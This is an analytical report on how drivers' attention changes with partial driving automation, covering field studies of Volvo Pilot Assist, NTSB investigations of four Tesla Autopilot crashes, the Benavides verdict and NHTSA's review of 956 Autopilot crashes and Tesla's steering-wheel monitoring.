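The best evidence on how driver attention changes over time comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which lent Volvo S90s to volunteers near Boston for four weeks. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, requires hands on the wheel. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the first ten drivers became more likely to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel as they got used to the system. Ian Reagan, the lead researcher,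 said in Hagerty's *Study highlights the dangers of partially autonomous cars* that the drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention after a month as at the start.

The team then added two more groups to the original ten drivers, who make up Group A. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reported the share of highway driving time that all 29 people spent on activities such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

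| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B were at first less occupied with other things under Pilot Assist than in manual driving, and later more occupied. This seems to show complacency developing within a month, but the last column gives the total for each whole group, and one person's long meal could account for much of the rise in Group B. That group's 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes of activity among ten people, almost all of it eating, grooming or handling objects.

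Group C provides more data but shows a different pattern. Its drivers were busy with other things about a third of the time from the start. They drove more on highways than the other groups, and their training had emphasised the system's benefits. They also had newer software, which kept the automatic steering on where the original version had cut out. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest in the published version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, that heavy use on roads where the system performs well may have produced the early rise. The trial cannot separate that from the effects of the training or the software, or from chance differences between these nine drivers and the other twenty.

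### Studies that found little change

Other studies found that drivers behaved much the same with Level 2 automation as without it. *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology* (Lennox, Scully and colleagues, 2024), a review by the engineering consultancy Exponent, cites a study in which Tesla drivers kept their eyes on the road 89% of the time with Autopilot on and did things other than driving about as often as in manual driving. The review contrasts this with an earlier analysis by Morando's team, in which drivers kept their eyes on the road 64% of the time with automation and 76% without it. *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, from the university research consortium Safe-D, concluded that excessive misuse may be less common than expected.

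Dunn and colleagues report that, in early results from a large MIT study, Tesla drivers either acted in anticipation of tricky situations or responded to them at once. In a separate interview study, Tesla drivers said they saved other activities for moments that seemed safe.

These findings can be reconciled with the others, because a driver who looks away more in total can choose quiet moments to do so and still catch most expected failures. This strategy does not protect against a stopped vehicle on an otherwise empty road, where a driver would feel safest looking down.

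Attention falls much further when the system also monitors the road. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, cite a 2024 study in which drivers directed 41% of their gaze at the road during automated driving, compared with 75% during manual driving. In their own Level 3 simulator study, 34 people had no other task, yet they looked for long periods at the display showing what the car was doing.

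### How a better system can lead to more crashes

A crash of the kind at issue here takes two failures. The system misses something, meaning that the car will crash unless the person steps in, and then the person misses it too. The crash rate is therefore a product:

crashes per mile = system misses per mile × chance that the person also misses

Suppose an early version of a system misses something once every 1,000 miles. The driver sees it err often, stays alert and catches all but 1% of the misses, which results in one crash per 100,000 miles. Engineers then improve the system until it misses something only once every 10,000 miles. The driver relaxes and now fails to catch 20% of the misses, which results in one crash per 50,000 miles. The crash rate has doubled even though the system misses things a tenth as often.

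In this invented example, the improvement would have reduced crashes if the driver had still caught more than 90% of the misses. Inattention can offset improvements only up to a point, because a driver can't overlook more misses than the system makes. If a car missed something once every million miles, even a person who never looked up would crash only once every million miles. The dangerous period comes before a system is that reliable, when it works well enough that drivers stop watching but still misses things often enough that they need to watch.

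Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk applied this reasoning to safety drivers in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), arguing that a driver's ability to catch failures changes as the software matures, so supervising can become harder as the car gets better. A company should therefore show that its safety drivers can handle the kind and frequency of failures expected at each stage of testing. A good record with an early prototype would not show that the same crew can safely supervise a later one.

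The human factor in the equation is the chance that a driver fails to act on a particular hazard that the system misses, not the share of time the driver spends looking away. A driver who glances down for two seconds may still have time to avoid a hazard that was visible for ten, and one who watches the road the whole time may still hit an object while waiting for the car to brake. As a system improves, the hazards it still misses could also be harder for people to handle if engineers fix the easy cases first.

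### How much evidence supports the curve

The example assumes that people miss a larger share of failures as failures become rarer. Nobody seems to have tested this on public roads by comparing otherwise similar systems with different failure rates. Rare failures are hard to study, as well as to supervise, because so few occur. The 120 drivers in the Virginia Tech study drove for about 116,000 minutes with some automation on, or about 116,000 miles at an assumed 60 mph. Over that distance, a system that failed once every 10,000 miles would have failed about 12 times. If drivers missed 20% of those failures, the study would have recorded two or three crashes.

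Scattered sources give reasonable support to the idea that people watch automation less closely as it becomes more reliable. The 1993 flying experiment found poor detection when automation behaved consistently, but its main comparison was between steady and changing reliability. The test-track result of 28% covers only one awkward hazard, hidden by the car ahead, after half an hour of nearly faultless driving. Accounts of Tesla users and safety drivers taking over because they anticipate errors fit the same pattern where failures are common. The claim that a better system causes more crashes depends on how steeply attention falls as reliability rises, which none of this evidence establishes.

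Crash data test the product directly, and so far they give some reason to doubt that the curve is as steep as in the example. Lennox and colleagues found that every statistically significant result in the crash studies they reviewed pointed to lower risk with Level 2 systems. Drivers may still be paying less attention, because crashes can fall even as drivers watch less if the system's own misses fall fast enough. However, most of the studies compared insurance claims for cars with and without the equipment, and could not establish whether anybody was using it.

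The reviewers adjusted Tesla's published crash rates to compare highway driving with and without Autopilot. The Autopilot rate was lower throughout and fell over time, while the rate without it stayed flat. If software improvements had reduced drivers' attention as much as in the example, the Autopilot rate should have risen. But the adjustment accounts only for road type, not for traffic, weather or who was driving, and the figures include only the crashes that Tesla counted.

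## Tesla crashes when monitoring relied on steering-wheel sensors

Between 2016 and 2019, four Teslas with Autopilot on ran into two trucks, a parked fire engine and a highway barrier. None of the drivers braked or steered to avoid the crash. At the time, Autopilot monitored driver engagement mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel. The NTSB investigated all four crashes and concluded each time that the design had let the driver stop paying attention. Investigators recovered records of a likely distraction, a game on the driver's phone, only in the Mountain View barrier crash. In the other three, they inferred inattention largely from the driver's failure to respond.

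### How steering-torque sensing worked

Autopilot detected a driver's hands by measuring torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. The weight of the hands was enough to register, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), its report on the Williston crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), on the Mountain View crash, reports that signalling a turn, pressing a button on the wheel or adjusting the cruise speed also counted as engagement.

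If the system did not detect the driver's hands on the wheel for long enough, a message on the instrument panel told the driver to hold it. A chime followed 15 seconds later, and a second chime 10 seconds after that. If the driver still had not responded five seconds later, the car slowed to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. Touching the wheel cancelled the warning and reset the timer.

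Tesla repeatedly changed the wait before the first message. In the Williston car, it was one to five minutes above 45 mph, and the message never appeared at lower speeds on a straight road. An update in September 2016 shortened the wait at higher speeds to two minutes on an open road and three minutes behind another vehicle. It also added a "strike-out" rule that took away automatic steering for the rest of the trip after three warnings. By the 2019 Delray Beach crash, the wait had fallen to about 25 seconds at 69 mph.

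The sensor could miss hands that rested on the wheel without producing torque, so the "hands detected" time in a crash report may understate how long the driver was holding on. The more serious safety problem is that a driver can hold the wheel with one hand while reading a phone in the other. The NTSB called torque a poor substitute for measuring engagement because driving is a visual task.

| Crash | Torque detected while Autopilot was on | Time since last detected input | Wait before first alert | Evidence of a distraction |
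| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Williston, May 2016 | 25 seconds of 37 minutes | 1 min 51 s | 1–5 minutes | None found |
| Culver City, January 2018 | 78 seconds of 29 minutes | 3 min 41 s | 10 minutes in slow traffic | Food, drink and a witness's report of a device |
| Mountain View, March 2018 | About 66% of the time | About 6 s | 3 minutes | Phone logs showing a game |
| Delray Beach, March 2019 | At most 2 of 10 seconds | 7.7 s | About 25 s | None found |

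In Culver City, Mountain View and Delray Beach, no alert was due when the car crashed. A car at 70 mph travels three and a half miles in three minutes, but the hazards in these crashes developed within seconds. A United Nations regulation of the period was much stricter, requiring lane-keeping systems to give a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel. That warning would still have come too late in Mountain View and Delray Beach.

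The steering-wheel sensor detected only one driver's hands for most of his time on Autopilot, and that driver had a game open on his phone.

### Williston, Florida, 2016

On a clear afternoon in May 2016, a truck turned left across a divided highway near Williston, into the path of a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph. Neither Autopilot nor the automatic emergency braking identified the trailer as a hazard. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver, a 40-year-old man.

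During the trip, the car displayed the message to hold the wheel seven times, and six of those times it also sounded the first chime. The driver always responded before the second chime. At one point, nearly six minutes passed between alerts without the system detecting his hands on the wheel. His last recorded action, almost two minutes before the crash, was to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit.

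The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. The hazard was probably visible for less time than that, because a witness saw the Tesla come over a rise before the truck began to turn, and a truck waiting in a turning lane is not yet in the way. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) estimates that the truck should have been visible to the Tesla driver for at least seven seconds. An attentive driver would normally have braked or steered in that time, so the Tesla driver was very likely not watching the road.

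Investigators did not establish what he was doing instead. Phone records showed no call or text near the time of the crash. Investigators found no evidence that he was using any of his devices, but his phone and one of his laptops were too badly damaged to examine conclusively. Tests for alcohol and drugs were negative, and there was no evidence of fatigue.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting him stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against. The NTSB also reported that investigators could not determine the reason for his inattention. These findings are compatible if overreliance explains why he felt free to stop watching the road, but not what he was doing at the time.

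The evidence for overreliance was that the driver went long stretches without detected input and used Autopilot on roads with cross traffic. Tesla's manual said automatic steering was intended only for "highways and limited-access roads", but the software did not enforce this limit. Board member Christopher Hart pointed out that the road was arguably a highway and that very few owners read the manual.

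### NHTSA's first inquiry

After the Williston crash, NHTSA investigated 43,781 Teslas and found no defect in Autopilot or in the automatic emergency braking. It closed the inquiry in January 2017, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report.

Both agencies found that the emergency braking was not designed to respond to crossing traffic. NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers and several suppliers about their systems, and none said theirs was designed to do so. NHTSA also accepted that a driver might be distracted for more than seven seconds, which it called "uncommon, but foreseeable".

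Under US law, a product may be defective if it poses an unreasonable risk when people misuse it in predictable ways. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had considered such misuse during development, including the possibility that a driver might fall asleep, and had addressed the unreasonable risk. The agency cited the steering-wheel check and the new strike-out rule. The NTSB found that the check, as it worked in the Williston car, was not an effective way to keep a driver engaged.

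The agencies disagreed partly because they have different jobs. NHTSA was deciding whether it had found a defect that called for further action, while the NTSB could recommend a better design without proving that the existing one was defective. NHTSA also said that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no defect existed.

NHTSA had some reason to expect the strike-out rule to help. The Williston driver triggered six chimes in one trip, so if he had behaved the same way under the new rule, it would have disabled his automatic steering before he reached the truck. But a driver could avoid a strike by touching the wheel when the first message appeared, without looking up for long. None of the drivers in the next three crashes triggered more than one chime during the final stretch of Autopilot driving before the crash.

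NHTSA also reported that crashes that set off an airbag fell by almost 40% per mile after Tesla installed automatic steering. The calculation covered all miles driven before and after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on, and only about a third of the cars had any mileage from before installation. The figure therefore cannot show that using Autopilot made driving safer, and it does not measure whether drivers were watching the road.

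By 2020 the NTSB was calling NHTSA's approach to overseeing automated vehicles "misguided" because it relied on waiting for problems to occur. The NTSB also said that NHTSA's defects office had failed to investigate thoroughly how drivers misused Autopilot and whether the monitoring worked. NHTSA returned to both questions in a later, much larger inquiry.

### Culver City, California, 2018

On the morning of 22 January 2018, a fire engine was parked diagonally across the carpool lane of a freeway in Culver City, with its emergency lights flashing, while its crew dealt with an earlier crash. A Model S was following another vehicle towards it at about 21 mph. Three to four seconds before impact, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane. Autopilot no longer detected anything in front, so it accelerated towards its set speed of 80 mph. The car hit the fire engine at 31 mph, but nobody was hurt.

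The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) says an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. The car covered about 115 feet in its last three seconds. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard on a dry road would have stopped in about 85 feet. The car's collision warning came half a second before impact, too late to help.

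In the last 14 minutes of the trip, the car displayed four messages to put hands on the wheel and sounded one chime. During the final 3 minutes 41 seconds, it detected no torque on the wheel but gave no warning. In traffic moving at 8 to 25 mph, that version of the software allowed ten minutes without hands on the wheel. Tesla had shortened this to two minutes by the time the NTSB published its report.

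There is more evidence about this driver's activities than about the Williston driver's, but it is inconsistent. He told the NTSB that he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and had kept a light touch on the wheel with his hand resting on his knee. He had told a police officer that the radio distracted him, but later said only that he might have been changing it. A witness in another vehicle thought he was looking down at a phone or other device in his left hand. The driver denied using his phone. Records ruled out calls and texts in the minutes before the crash, but not the use of apps.

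The driver said he never saw the fire engine, and he didn't brake, so he was very likely inattentive, whatever the distraction was. The NTSB attributed the crash to his inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, his use of it contrary to Tesla's warnings, and a design that allowed him to stop attending to the road. He doesn't seem to have believed that the car could drive itself. He told investigators that the name Autopilot was inaccurate because the car couldn't do so, though he also described the system as reliable.

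Tesla responded in an emailed statement quoted by Fortune (2019) that drivers using Autopilot were safer than those driving without assistance. It said the system "repeatedly reminds drivers of their responsibility to remain attentive" and prevents them from using Autopilot if they ignore the warnings. That defence does not apply to the end of this trip, because the driver received no warning in the last few minutes. Tesla also said it had adjusted the intervals between warnings.

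### Mountain View, California, 2018

Two months later, a 38-year-old Apple software engineer was travelling south in a Model X on Highway 101 in Mountain View, on a route he took to work several times a week. Where a carpool exit split off to the left, Autopilot steered the car out of its lane and into the paved triangle between the highway and the exit. The car was then 5.9 seconds from a concrete barrier. Because it detected no vehicle ahead, it accelerated from 62 mph and hit the damaged crash cushion in front of the barrier at 71 mph. The driver died in hospital.

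The NTSB blamed the steering error on limits in Autopilot's vision software. The lane markings were worn, and Tesla's engineers thought the system had probably lost track of its lane line or picked up a stronger one. Neither the collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking activated, because Tesla had not designed them to detect a crash cushion. The driver did not react either, although his view was clear and two traffic cones stood near the barrier.

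The driver's phone provided evidence that was missing in the other three crashes. Its diagnostic logs showed that a strategy game was active during the trip and in the foreground when the car crashed. In the 11 and a half minutes before the crash, the phone used an average of 204 kilobytes of data a minute, compared with less than 1 kilobyte a minute overnight. The NTSB gives about 200 as typical for online play. The logs also showed that the game was active on each of the previous four mornings while he was driving to work with Autopilot on.

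The logs could not show whether he was holding the phone, and his wife said that he loved games but never played them while driving. The NTSB therefore wrote that distraction by the game was "likely". That seems fair, because the logs, the data use and his lack of any response all support it.

The driver also knew that Autopilot had trouble at this spot, but this did not keep him watching for it on every trip. Four days before the crash, he texted a friend that Autopilot had almost steered him into the median again that morning. The car's data for that day, and for another trip in February, show Autopilot steering left in what appeared to be the same area and the driver correcting it within two seconds.

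During the final 19 minutes, all on Autopilot, the driver received two visual alerts, one of which was followed by a chime. The sensor detected no torque on the steering wheel in the last six seconds or so, but that was far too short a time to trigger another alert. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the steering error and the driver's lack of response, which it attributed to distraction and overreliance. It found that ineffective monitoring had contributed by making it easier for him to become complacent. Another car had wrecked the crash cushion 11 days earlier, which made his injuries worse, and the NTSB thought he would most likely have survived if the state had repaired it in time.

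In June 2018 Tesla added an alert that warns drivers with no hands on the wheel immediately, rather than after a fixed wait, when the car detects unusual lane lines, or finds no valid lane and has no vehicle to follow. The NTSB could not tell whether the alert would have prevented the crash.

### Delray Beach, Florida, 2019

The crash in Delray Beach closely resembled the one in Williston. Before dawn on 1 March 2019, a truck pulled out of a farm driveway without stopping and began crossing a divided highway. A Model 3 travelling at 69 mph, 14 mph over the limit, went under the trailer. The crash tore off the car's roof and killed its 50-year-old driver. Again, neither Autopilot nor the collision-avoidance systems reacted to the truck.

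The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) describes a crash in which the driver switched on automatic steering 9.9 seconds before impact. The steering-wheel sensor detected no torque for the last 7.7 seconds, and the car gave no alert. Tesla told investigators that this period was too short to trigger one.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action, and that this driver was probably relying too much on Autopilot. The evidence is weaker than in the other three crashes. Security video shows that the truck started to cross only after another car passed in front of it about four seconds before impact. At 69 mph a car covers about 400 feet in four seconds, and an alert driver would have needed nearly all of that distance to stop. The road was unlit, although the trailer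 had side lights and reflective tape.

Still, even a driver who reacted too late to stop would normally have braked or swerved before impact, and this driver did neither. Inattention is therefore the most likely explanation, but this does not show how long it lasted. The 7.7 seconds without steering torque are weak evidence, because the sensor can miss hands resting on the wheel. Phone records showed no call or text at the time, and tests found no alcohol or drugs. His wife, who had ridden with him while he used Autopilot, described him as vigilant.

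The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also listed three contributing factors: an Autopilot design that let the driver stop paying attention, Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that carmakers impose such limits. Tesla had designed Autopilot for roads without cross traffic, but the five-mile stretch of highway around the crash had 34 side roads and driveways.

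Tesla replied that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. The SAE standard does leave that decision to the driver. Tesla also said that drivers could use Autopilot safely on roads with or without a central divider, provided they paid attention and were prepared to take over, but the drivers in the Williston and Delray Beach crashes were not paying attention. NHTSA told the NTSB that it had no plans to develop a method for checking the limits and would act if it identified a pattern of defects.

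After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to restrict their Level 2 systems to suitable conditions and to find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. Five replied with their plans. Tesla had sent no formal response by early 2020, though it had given investigators details of its revised alert timings. In April 2026 the NTSB still listed both recommendations as open but now rated the carmakers' response as acceptable.

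### Key Largo and the Benavides trial

Less than two months after the Delray Beach crash, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on near Key Largo when he dropped his phone and reached down to find it. The car ran through a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

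McGee admitted that he had been reaching for the phone and said he had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in its way. His account is direct evidence of both distraction and overreliance, although a driver facing blame for a death has a reason to emphasise his trust in the car.

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla. They argued that Autopilot was defective, partly because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for, and that the company had not adequately warned drivers. Tesla replied that McGee alone was responsible. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla said no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

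In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the blame to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

The percentages measure legal responsibility, which the NTSB does not assign. They do not estimate how much a better monitoring system would have reduced the risk. But the jury, like the NTSB, did not treat the driver's inattention as a complete explanation. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

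## The pattern in 956 reported Autopilot crashes

NHTSA opened a second inquiry into Autopilot in August 2021 because Teslas had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles. *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (NHTSA, 2021) lists eleven such crashes since January 2018, the first in Culver City. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. Most happened after dark, at scenes that responders had marked with flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. In each case the driver had switched on Autopilot, or its cruise control alone, before reaching the scene.

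NHTSA's inquiry began as a preliminary evaluation, PE21-020, and became a fuller engineering analysis, EA22002, in June 2022. By the time it closed in April 2024, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes. It could look for what many crashes had in common, though it knew much less about each driver than the NTSB had learned from studying a few Tesla crashes in depth.

### Sixteen crashes at emergency scenes

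NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), which announced the upgrade, dropped one of the original eleven crashes because the Tesla had hit an unlit vehicle parked out of traffic. It added six others, some involving road-maintenance trucks. All 16 happened on controlled-access highways, the kind of road for which Tesla designed Autopilot, so use on an unsuitable road, a factor in the Delray Beach crash, does not explain them.

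In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes for which NHTSA had detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

Collision warnings activated in most of the 16 crashes, but only immediately before impact. Automatic emergency braking activated in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact, so a driver relying on the car to signal trouble had almost no time to react.

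### How NHTSA sorted the crashes

The 956 crashes were those in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was on during the crash or shortly before it. NHTSA reviewed them in two samples. For 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022, it examined the available video, event data recorders and vehicle logs in detail. The other 510, from August 2022 to August 2023, came from reports under the Standing General Order. For these, NHTSA relied mainly on Tesla's written narratives and had video and logs for only some of the crashes. It rated its confidence in each of these assessments based on the data Tesla had.

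| Group | First sample | Second sample | Total | Fatal crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Kept** | | | | |
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver accidentally overrode the automatic steering | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| **Set aside** | | | | |
| Another vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
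| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Test version of Full Self-Driving | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| **All crashes** | **446** | **510** | **956** | **29** |

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the inquiry, sets aside 489 crashes, just over half, and bases its findings on the other 467. Most of the exclusions are reasonable, since a crash in which another car hits a Tesla from behind reveals little about whether the Tesla driver was watching the road. But both drivers can be at fault, as in the Williston and Delray Beach crashes, where the truck driver failed to yield and the Tesla driver failed to react. NHTSA's summary gives no rule for classifying such crashes. Some of the 165 crashes blamed on another vehicle may also have involved an inattentive Tesla driver.

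Frontal collisions fell from 57% of the crashes that NHTSA kept from the first sample to 31% of those from the second, while the share involving a loss of grip rose from 21% to 43%. Better software or differences in how the agency found the crashes could explain these changes, so they are poor evidence that drivers had become more attentive.

### Which groups bear on inattention

The 211 frontal collisions are the most relevant. In these crashes the car was heading towards a vehicle, person or object, Autopilot did not respond adequately, and the driver needed to brake or steer. NHTSA notes that these crashes are often severe because the car hits the obstacle at high speed when neither the system nor the driver reacts appropriately. All 13 fatal crashes among the 467 belong to this group, and they killed 14 people. NHTSA also reports 49 injuries, but its table shows that these all came from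 the first sample, so the full number was probably higher.

Two of the later crashes resemble cases the NTSB had already investigated or warned about. In July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia. The crash was fatal and much like the one in Williston. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the truck in time to avoid it. In March 2023, a Model Y in North Carolina seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. The agency thought an attentive driver could have avoided that crash or made it less severe, but based this on publicly available information.

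The 111 crashes involving accidental overrides are harder to interpret. The driver turned the wheel far enough to cancel the automatic steering, apparently without realising it, and the car drifted out of its lane while the cruise control kept it moving. Of the 55 such crashes in the first sample, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. NHTSA considered a lack of driver engagement, combined with Autopilot's design, the key contributor. An attentive driver should notice the car leaving its lane, but even someone watching the road can be unsure for a second or two whether the car is steering. These crashes may therefore involve misunderstanding as much as looking away.

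The 145 crashes in which the Tesla lost grip are the weakest evidence of inattention. The car typically skidded on a wet road and left its lane almost at once, so even an alert driver might not have recovered. The driver may have erred earlier by using Autopilot at that speed in heavy rain. That is poor supervision, but an attentive driver could make the same mistake.

### Five seconds at 70 mph

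NHTSA could measure how long the hazard was visible in 109 of the 143 frontal collisions in its first sample. The distances in the last column assume a steady 70 mph.

| Hazard visible for | Crashes | Share | Distance covered at 70 mph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% | At least 1,027 feet |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% | 513 to 1,027 feet |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% | 205 to 513 feet |
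| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% | Under 205 feet |

The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, or 54% of the crashes with enough data to measure this. The result does not depend heavily on the 34 others. If none of those had given the driver five seconds, the share would fall to 41%, and if all of them had, it would rise to 65%.

A rough calculation shows how much a driver can do in five seconds. At 70 mph a car covers 102.7 feet per second, so a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 154 feet before the brakes come on. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 22.5 feet per second every second, and the braking distance is:

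speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 102.7² ÷ (2 × 22.5) ≈ 234 feet

The car stops after about 388 feet, with 125 feet to spare. Even a driver who took 2.5 seconds to react would stop just short of the obstacle. On a wet road with a little over half the grip, the driver with the quicker reaction would still hit it, but at about 25 mph instead of 70. The driver might also be able to steer around it.

The same driver needs about 3.8 seconds of warning to stop short of the obstacle on a dry road, so braking could probably have prevented some, but not all, of the crashes with two to five seconds of warning. With only two seconds, the driver would brake for half a second and hit the obstacle at about 62 mph. NHTSA therefore claims only that an attentive driver could have made the fastest-developing crashes less severe.

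The measured times probably overstate somewhat how long even a perfectly attentive driver would have had to react. A reviewer who knows that a car has stopped ahead will look for it in the video, whereas a driver has to notice it and then work out that it isn't moving, which could take a second or more at 500 feet. That delay is a much less convincing explanation for a crash when the hazard was visible for ten seconds, or was a fire engine with its lights flashing.

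### Late braking and late steering

NHTSA used recorders and logs to determine how drivers responded in 135 crashes. The driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82% of them, and steered that late or not at all in 78%. Together, these percentages mean that in at least 60% of the crashes, the driver had neither braked nor steered by one second before impact.

Some of these drivers may not have had time to respond earlier. If a hazard appears two seconds before impact, an alert driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react will brake half a second before the crash and would count among the 82%. The agency published the hazard-visible times and the responses separately, so its figures do not show how many drivers had five seconds and still did nothing.

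Short warning times cannot explain most of the late braking, because only eight of the 109 measured hazards were visible for less than two seconds. A driver who has five seconds of warning and takes 1.5 seconds to react would normally brake 3.5 seconds before impact. Together, the visibility and braking figures make it very likely that many of these drivers were inattentive, though they do not show exactly how many.

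### Drivers who passed the attention check

NHTSA found that drivers crashed even though they had met Tesla's requirements for showing engagement. The clearest examples are the eleven emergency-scene crashes with detailed data. In all eleven, the car recorded the driver's hands on the wheel before impact. Only two of the drivers had received an alert in the five minutes before the crash, and four had received none during their final stretch on Autopilot.

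The Culver City crash does not fit that description, because the car had detected no torque on the wheel for nearly four minutes. The crash may not have been among the eleven, or the agency may have defined "hands on the wheel" more loosely.

By the time of the upgrade, NHTSA had also closely reviewed 191 crashes of various kinds. It set aside 85 and found signs in about half of the remaining 106 that the driver had not responded adequately. Detailed logs existed for 43 of the 106, and in 37 of those the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second. Those 37 cases are limited evidence that the check had failed, because a driver who looks up just before a crash will probably grab the wheel. The lack of earlier alerts is better evidence, since it covers minutes of driving before the emergency.

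Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, said that checking hand position measures neither engagement nor the ability to respond (Krisher, 2022, *An investigation into 16 Tesla ‘Autopilot’ car crashes just got more serious*). He did not think that cameras watching the driver's eyes, such as those in General Motors' Super Cruise, would entirely solve the problem, because "people can look engaged and not be engaged".

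In 2017 NHTSA accepted the steering-wheel check as part of Tesla's answer to foreseeable misuse, but this time it decided the check was not good enough. It reasoned that a driver's misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly if the design makes that misuse foreseeable. By 2024 it considered the pattern of avoidable frontal collisions enough to find a defect.

### Autopilot and other Level 2 designs

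NHTSA wrote to twelve other carmakers in 2021 about their Level 2 systems and later tested some of the cars. The agency compared how strongly each system controlled the car, where it worked, what it could detect, how it monitored the driver and how easily a driver could switch it on. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it allowed its system to do a great deal while monitoring the driver only weakly.

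The difference was especially clear when a driver turned the wheel. Autopilot resisted, and if the driver kept turning, the automatic steering switched off. In the other cars the agency tested, automatic steering paused while the driver made the correction and then resumed by itself. Tesla's design can discourage drivers from taking part in the steering. It also helps explain the 111 accidental overrides, because a small correction could leave a Tesla with cruise control on but nobody steering.

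NHTSA also criticised the name Autopilot, which it thought could lead drivers to trust the system too much. Other makers generally used words such as "assist" or "team". It is uncertain whether the name affected the drivers who crashed. The Culver City driver told investigators that the name was inaccurate, but he had still failed to see a fire engine.

The agency compared designs rather than relying on a simple comparison of crash rates, partly because carmakers differ so much in how they learn of crashes. It also did not publish how long hazards were visible before crashes involving other makes. The design comparison gives good reasons to expect more inattention with Autopilot than with a system that checks the driver more strictly, but it does not measure the difference.

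### What a sample of crashes leaves out

Suppose Autopilot fails to respond to 1,000 stopped vehicles, each visible for at least five seconds, and drivers brake in time for 990 of them. In the other ten cases, the driver does nothing for five seconds and the car crashes. Someone who studied only the crashes would find that every driver was inattentive, even though drivers braked in time in 99% of the cases where Autopilot failed.

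NHTSA's sample contains no successful interventions, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of drivers failed to supervise Autopilot. The agency also published no matching analysis of manually driven Teslas. Inattentive drivers of ordinary cars hit stopped vehicles too, and a sample of those crashes would probably also contain many late responses. The figures therefore do not establish that Autopilot made drivers less attentive.

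Crash counts are easier to interpret alongside the miles driven. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, has argued that five crashes in a million miles mean something very different from five in 100. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2021) asked how far each car had travelled with the system on, but its 2024 findings give no crash rate. The agency concluded without one that Tesla's check let foreseeable inattention go uncorrected, but it would need one to show whether drivers were better or worse off with Autopilot on.

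A late response also does not show where the driver was looking. Some of these drivers may have been watching the obstacle and waiting for the car to brake, as in the test-track experiments by Victor and his colleagues. NHTSA's conclusion that drivers were not engaged enough covers them as well as drivers who were asleep or looking away. A camera that detects closed eyes would do little to prevent a crash when the driver is looking straight ahead and trusting the car.

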